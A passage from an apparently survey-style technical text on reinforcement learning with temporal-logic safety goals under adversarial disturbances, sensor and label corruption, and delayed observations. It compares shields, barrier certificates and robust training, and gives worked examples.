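The answer to infeasibility is weaker. The formula for $u^*$ always returns a permitted input, but in the edge example with a push of 1.2, that input cannot keep the robot safe. A barrier filter in the same position has no solution to its quadratic program, which an engineer can use as an alarm, but the actor gives no such warning. A filter also applies its inequality from the first step, whereas the actors start with untrained weights and depend on the stability theorem for safety while they learn.

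### Later work

Much of the later work relaxed other assumptions and left out the adversary. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Intermittent, Optimal, and Safe Continuous-Time Learning for Trajectory Tracking* (2021), Sun and Vamvoudakis, with other colleagues, extended the approach to a controller that follows a moving reference and updates its input only intermittently, which saves communication. They dropped the adversarial input from the model, still divided the automaton by hand, and simulated only the first sub-problem.

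Cohen and Belta (2021), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Approximate Optimal Control with Temporal Logic Specifications*, automate the choice of path. At each automaton state, their controller picks the next region to minimise the number of transitions left before acceptance. They combine this number with the value functions of the individual journeys into a certificate that the system reaches acceptance in finite time. The system's own motion $f$ may be unknown, because the controller learns it while running. But the method covers only formulas that a finite run can satisfy, so it also excludes recurring goals.

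Mahmud and colleagues keep the barrier transformation but allow unknown parameters in the equations. Their learner stores past data, so the signal has to be rich only for an initial period. The system may need a fallback controller during that period, although in their simulations the period was so short that it did not need one. *Safety aware model-based reinforcement learning for optimal control* (2021) extends the transformation to systems whose controller cannot measure the whole state.

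A different kind of certificate can handle recurring goals. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Patching Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions for Temporal Logic Specifications with Bounded Controls*, start from a run that satisfies the formula and has a finite beginning followed by a loop. They divide the run into stages and compute a combined Lyapunov and barrier function for each. Each function's level set marks out states from which the controller can complete that stage safely within its control limits. A solver verifies the conditions on these functions. The method also checks that every target region lies inside the certified set for the next stage, so the controller can repeat the loop forever.

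This addresses three of the difficulties above, because it includes loops, limits on the motors and an explicit set of safe starting points. In simulation, a robot repeated a transfer task with 16 journeys from 20 starting points. Each control step took 0.63 milliseconds, compared with 2.60 for a filter that solved a quadratic program. A real quadrotor also followed a planned route with two recurring goals. But the controller does not learn, and the formal guarantee applies only to the model without disturbances. After a push, the controller can plan again as long as the system is still inside a certified set, but a persistent adversary may be able to push it out of that set.

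*Linear Temporal Logic Satisfaction in Adversarial Environments Using Secure Control Barrier Certificates* models the defender and the adversary as players in a discrete-time stochastic game. The defender maximises the probability of satisfying a safety formula over a finite period, so the method does not cover tasks that never end.

*STLGame* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) returns to continuous states and actions, and trains one side to maximise the satisfaction of a signal temporal logic formula and the other to minimise it. It uses fictitious self-play, in which each side repeatedly trains against the other's past behaviour, and aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. Such a policy is the most robust choice against unseen opponents. This resembles the saddle point that Sun and Vamvoudakis seek, but the opponent's objective is the formula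 itself rather than a cost that rewards it for saving effort. An equilibrium policy still can't make up for a lack of control authority, so if the opponent can push at 1.2 and the robot at only 1, the robot can only delay the fall.

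## When the adversary corrupts sensors or labels

The methods so far assume that the controller receives the true state and the automaton receives true labels. An adversary who can falsify either may cause a robot to walk off a ledge, even if the robot is strong enough to resist every push.

### Attacks on a reward machine

A reward machine is an automaton that outputs rewards. After each step, a labelling function detects which propositions are true and passes them to the machine as a label $\sigma$. A machine in state $u$ then outputs the reward $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$ and moves to state $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$. The agent chooses its next action based on its observation and the machine's state, which serves as the agent's memory.

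Lorenzo Nodari's master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent that presses a button in one room to make a cookie appear in another. The agent sees only the room it is in, so once it has left the button, the reward machine's state is the agent's only record that there is a cookie to fetch.

The attacker in Nodari's study targets the labelling function. It acts only after training and can change labels before they reach the agent, but it cannot alter the environment, the policy or the machine. It can observe the labels but does not know the policy or the machine's structure. Its only aim is to make the agent fail. In most of the experiments, the attacker withholds labels, and the labels it forges are random.

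The agents were neural networks trained in three small grid worlds. Without an attack, they completed all 1,000 test episodes. The table shows how often they failed under attack.

| World | Half of the labels hit at random, withheld | Half of the labels hit at random, forged | Chosen labels withheld, most harmful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie | 12% | 55% | 100% |
| Keys | 59% | 81% | 100% |
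| Symbol | 0% | 7% | 70% |

Persistent attacks did much more harm than one-time attacks. In Cookie World, one attack hid the label for the pressed button only the first time it appeared. No agent failed, because each could go back and press the button again. When the attacker hid the label every time, every episode failed.

The most harmful attacks changed well over half of the labels, which an operator might notice. In Keys World, however, changing fewer than 0.3 per cent of the labels caused failure in 66 per cent of episodes. That figure comes from the only agent in its group of ten that had learned the task properly. Ten other agents, trained with extra rewards for progress through the machine, failed in about 4 per cent of episodes when a similar attack changed 0.8 per cent of their labels. Withholding 1 per cent of labels at random made these agents fail about 1 per cent of the time,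 so a test with random errors would have underestimated the danger even for them.

### What a false label does to a formula

Nodari did not use LTL, but an LTL automaton reads labels in the same way as a reward machine. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) warns that unreliable labels compromise both reward machines and LTL objectives.

The harm from a false label depends on the formula. An attacker who can only withhold labels cannot make the automaton record a delivery that never happened, so $\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{atB}$ never looks satisfied when it isn't. But the attacker can hide a fall, so $\mathbf{G}\neg\mathit{fallen}$ can look satisfied when it has been violated.

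An attacker who forges $\mathit{fallen}$ once sends the automaton to "violated" permanently. A learner trained only to satisfy the formula assigns every action in that state a value of 0, so its policy need not keep the robot off the ledge. An attacker who hides $\mathit{atB}$ to disrupt endless deliveries, however, must keep hiding it, because the automaton resumes progress the next time it receives the true label.

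### False observations and cost limits

An attacker can also leave the labels alone and falsify the observations from which the policy chooses its actions. Much of the evidence on safety under such attacks comes from constrained reinforcement learning, which uses costs instead of LTL. The agent maximises its reward while keeping its expected discounted cost below a limit $\eta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le\eta.$$

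Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, studied attacks in which the error in one observation depends on the error before it. If $p_t$ is the error at step $t$, the attacker must obey

$$\lVert p_t-p_{t-1}\rVert\le\bar\epsilon_t,\qquad \bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\lVert p_{t-1}\rVert,$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The errors change smoothly, but the permitted change grows. Suppose that $\bar\epsilon$ starts at 1 centimetre, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the first reading is correct. After ten more steps, the attacker can have shifted the robot's position reading by 36 centimetres, although the error never grew by more than 10 centimetres in one step. An alarm that looks for sudden jumps could miss this. A separate limit $\epsilon$ keeps each reading within a fixed distance of the truth.

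The defence estimates the worst cost that such errors could cause. Let $\Omega(s)$ be the set of actions that the policy might take in state $s$ if the attacker replaced the observation with any other within distance $\epsilon$. The worst-case cost then satisfies

$$Q_c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'\in\Omega(s')}Q_c(s',a')\Big].$$

Training keeps this cost, rather than the ordinary one, below the limit. The equation takes the worst reading separately at each step, so an exact solution covers every pattern of errors over time, including correlated ones, as long as each error stays within $\epsilon$. In practice, a neural network estimates the solution, and that estimate may be wrong.

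Xu and colleagues also make the agent's rewards harder to predict, so that an attacker cannot easily learn from them how to do damage. This gives little protection against an adversary who already knows where the ledge is. In four tasks, the full method reduced the cost under correlated attacks by a factor of up to 191 compared with existing methods, and raised the reward by a factor of up to 1.34. But satisfying $\mathbf{G}\neg\mathit{fallen}$ would require a cost of zero, which even a large reduction may not achieve.

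Cost limits only partly carry over to LTL. If a fall costs 1 and ends the run, the undiscounted expected cost equals the probability of falling, so a limit of 0.05 guarantees that the safety formula is satisfied with probability at least 0.95. This guarantee fails under discounting. With $\gamma=0.99$, a fall at step 300 counts as only 0.049, so a policy that is certain to fall then still meets the limit. A limit on falls also does not enforce the requirement to keep making deliveries forever.

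Simpler defences clean up the observations before the policy uses them. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of attacks and defences in lunar-lander and driving simulations, again measuring performance without LTL. Some defences did more harm than the attacks. Temporal smoothing, which averages the last three observations, consistently worked well. But the benchmark's attacks computed each error from the current observation alone, and averaging works less well against a slow drift. In the example above, the average of the last three errors is still 27 centimetres.

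### A certified bound for a whole run

A certificate gives a lower bound on a policy's performance against every attack within a stated limit, whereas testing the policy against known attacks does not prove that it can survive a new one. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* computes such bounds for reward in runs of fixed length, under a total error budget $\epsilon$.

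The method adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation before the policy uses it. A small shift in the observation is then hard to distinguish from the noise, so it can change the policy's behaviour only slightly. An earlier result by Kumar and colleagues, on which the paper builds, shows how the noise limits the damage. If the noisy policy succeeds with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, its probability of success under attack is at least

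$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\epsilon/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\epsilon$ limits the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The bound holds even if the attacker adapts its errors during the run.

This result also applies to LTL formulas that are decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "don't fall in the next 100 steps". If success means satisfying the formula, the certificate is a lower bound on the worst-case satisfaction probability. However, if the adversary gets a new error budget at every step, the bound weakens as the run gets longer. For example, with $p=0.99$ and a limit of $0.1\sigma$ on each error, the total budget over $T$ steps is $0.1\sigma\sqrt{T}$. The certified probability is then about 0.91 for 100 steps, 0.63 for 400 and 0.20 for 1,000, and it is 0 for an endless run.

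The 2026 paper extends certificates to an objective that gives bad runs more weight,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big],\qquad \beta<0,$$

where $R$ is the total discounted reward. Training with some aversion to risk generally raised the certified bounds, especially when the error budget was large. Too much aversion lowered them again because the policies became overly cautious.

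### Actions that are safe in every possible state

Shields have a standard defence against uncertain observations, which is to allow only actions that are safe in every state the agent might be in. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combine this defence with deep reinforcement learning. Their shield keeps a set $B$ of possible states. When the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $z$, the new set is

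$$B'=\{s' : P(s,a,s')>0 \text{ for some } s\in B,\ \text{and } O(z\mid s')>0\},$$

where $O(z\mid s')$ is the probability of observing $z$ in state $s'$. The shield allows an action only if every set that could result is one from which the agent can stay safe.

The guarantee depends only on which events are possible, not on how likely they are, as in the safety games behind other shields. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) also stresses this point. For a safety formula, the guarantee therefore holds even if an adversary picks the worst of the possible transitions and observations at every step. For example, if position errors never exceed half a metre, the designer can list every reading within half a metre of the true position as possible, and the robot will stay safe even if an adversary chooses all the errors.

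The list $B$ must contain every state the robot could be in. Carr and colleagues allow the model to include transitions that never occur, but require the observation model to be correct. If an adversary sends a reading that the model rules out in the true state, the true state drops out of $B$, and the shield then blocks actions based on states the robot is not in. A crude forgery may leave $B$ empty, which can serve as an alarm, but a careful adversary will choose readings that fit some other state.

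Carr and colleagues also let the shield keep a target reachable, so an agent that keeps trying every permitted action will reach it with probability 1. This part of the guarantee assumes that the environment behaves randomly. An adversary who can always choose the least helpful outcome may prevent the agent from ever reaching the target.

In their experiments, telling the agent which states were possible was not enough to keep it safe, and even trained agents sometimes acted unsafely without a shield. Agents trained with a shield stayed safe after the experimenters gradually switched it off. In Könighofer and colleagues' *Snake* experiments, by contrast, shielded agents mostly became less safe without their shield. Gradually withdrawing a shield may help an agent learn to imitate it, but the imitation does not guarantee safety against an adversary.

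### Two states that look alike

Sometimes no action is safe in every possible state. Suppose a robot is on one of two platforms, X and Y, which look the same to its sensors, and it can only step left or right. Only left is safe on X, and only right is safe on Y. The shield has to forbid left in case the robot is on Y and right in case it is on X, which leaves no allowed action.

Carr and colleagues warn that such deadlocks can occur when a shield considers only whether each action leads directly to a bad state. A shield that looks far enough ahead will keep the robot away from the platforms if there is another route. The shield may also use the robot's history. If the robot came through a door that leads only to X, then $B$ contains only X and the shield allows left. But if the robot starts on one of the platforms with no such clue, no shield can guarantee its safety. If the robot could wait,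 it would be safe but would never make its delivery.

Adding a camera that identifies the platform correctly 99 per cent of the time does not help this kind of shield, because the other platform is still possible. A designer may be tempted to trust the camera. The table gives the robot's chance of taking a safe step.

| Rule | Camera wrong 1% of the time at random | Adversary chooses the camera's reading |
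|---|---|---|
| Follow the camera | 0.99 | 0 |
| Ignore the camera and toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Allow only actions that are safe on both platforms | no action | no action |

Tossing the coin is the best the robot can do against an adversary who cannot predict the result. Better software would not help, because the robot has no other information about which platform it is on.

Tracking possible states also takes a lot of computation, since the robot's 14 positions form 16,383 non-empty sets. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of observations that look alike, and uses smaller sub-shields to limit this growth.

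### Readings that arrive late

An accurate reading can mislead the robot if it is old. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), observations arrive a fixed number of steps late, so the agent in effect has to choose its actions that many steps in advance. The shield again comes from a safety game, but the agent doesn't know the latest moves.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from an edge, and the wind can push it up to 1 metre towards the edge at each step. The robot can cancel the push by walking away from the edge. If its distance reading is current, it can safely stand still for one step at 2 metres. If the reading is two steps old and the robot has stood still since, the wind may already have pushed it 2 metres closer to the edge. It can then safely stand still for another step only if the old reading was at least 4 metres.

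A direct calculation needs a game that grows exponentially with the delay. The 2023 method avoids some of this work by increasing the delay one step at a time. If the agent cannot stay safe when starting from a state under a short delay, it cannot under a longer one either, so the method can discard that state early. The 2025 thesis *Towards Responsible AI* extends the approach to agents whose memory is shorter than the delay.

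This defence can still work when an adversary delays messages by varying amounts, as long as the delay has a known upper limit. If each reading carries a trustworthy time stamp, the robot can hold it until it is as old as the limit, so that all readings have the same delay. If the adversary can block messages altogether, there is no limit and the guarantee fails. The shield also doesn't protect against readings that are false as well as late.

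### Learning with uncertain labels

An agent that guards against every possible error at every step can be left with no action it considers safe. A less cautious approach assigns each label a probability. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* treats uncertain labels as partial observations and compares several ways for an agent to use them.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, go further and learn the reward machine itself from unreliable labels. The agent keeps a belief $b_t(u)$, the probability that the machine is in state $u$, and updates it by

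$$b_{t+1}(u')=\sum_{u}b_t(u)\sum_{\sigma:\,\delta_u(u,\sigma)=u'}\Pr(\sigma).$$

The probability of each label comes from the sensor's known error rates. In one example, 2 of 108 cells contain a coffee machine, and the coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When the sensor detects coffee, the probability that it is really there is

$$\frac{0.99\times2}{0.99\times2+0.01\times106}\approx0.65.$$

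The figure is this low because there are so many empty cells that false alarms are about half as common as true detections.

Random false alarms also add up over time. If a sensor has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly reporting $\mathit{atB}$ at each step, an automaton that uses its readings unchecked has a 63 per cent chance of recording a false delivery within 100 steps. Parac and colleagues saw a related effect when they made all the relevant sensors unreliable. With a correct, hand-written machine, the agent's belief that it had finished kept rising by mistake, which ended some runs early. The learned machine did better because this belief rose more slowly.

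They tested the method on three tasks in a grid and three in a continuous world, with sensors as little as 80 per cent reliable. It usually matched agents that had the hand-written machine, while an earlier method that treated every label as correct did much worse once errors appeared. With 80 per cent reliability, agents learned well when they had to visit up to three places in order, began to struggle with four, and did very badly with five. Successful runs without any label errors become exponentially rarer as the sequence gets longer.

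The method assumes that the error rates are known, that each sensor's errors depend only on that sensor, and that the agent always knows for certain when a task has ended. Its belief update also treats each reading as new evidence. Parac and colleagues give an example in which an agent stays in one cell and gets the same detection three times. Its belief that it has found coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. They found that this had little effect in their experiments, where the errors were not malicious. An adversary could repeat a false detection to make the agent more confident each time.

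### Counting sensors instead of errors

Known error rates no longer hold when an adversary chooses the errors, because a sensor that was right 99 times in 100 during testing can be wrong exactly when its reading matters. Errors also stop being independent if the adversary can make several sensors give false readings together. A limit on what the adversary can tamper with is a more durable assumption. Suppose that three separate sensors each detect whether the robot is at B, and the automaton uses the majority reading. Any sensor that the adversary does not control is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

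| Sensors the adversary controls | Chance that the majority can be wrong at a given step |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0003 |
| One | 0.02 |
| Two | 1 |

If the adversary controls one of the three sensors, the majority is wrong only when at least one of the other two also makes a mistake. Over a long run these mistakes will occur, so voting alone cannot guarantee an "always" formula. If the other two sensors never made mistakes, the adversary could falsify its sensor's reading at every step and the automaton would still receive true labels. Reading a single sensor three times does not give this protection, because an adversary who controls that sensor controls all three readings.
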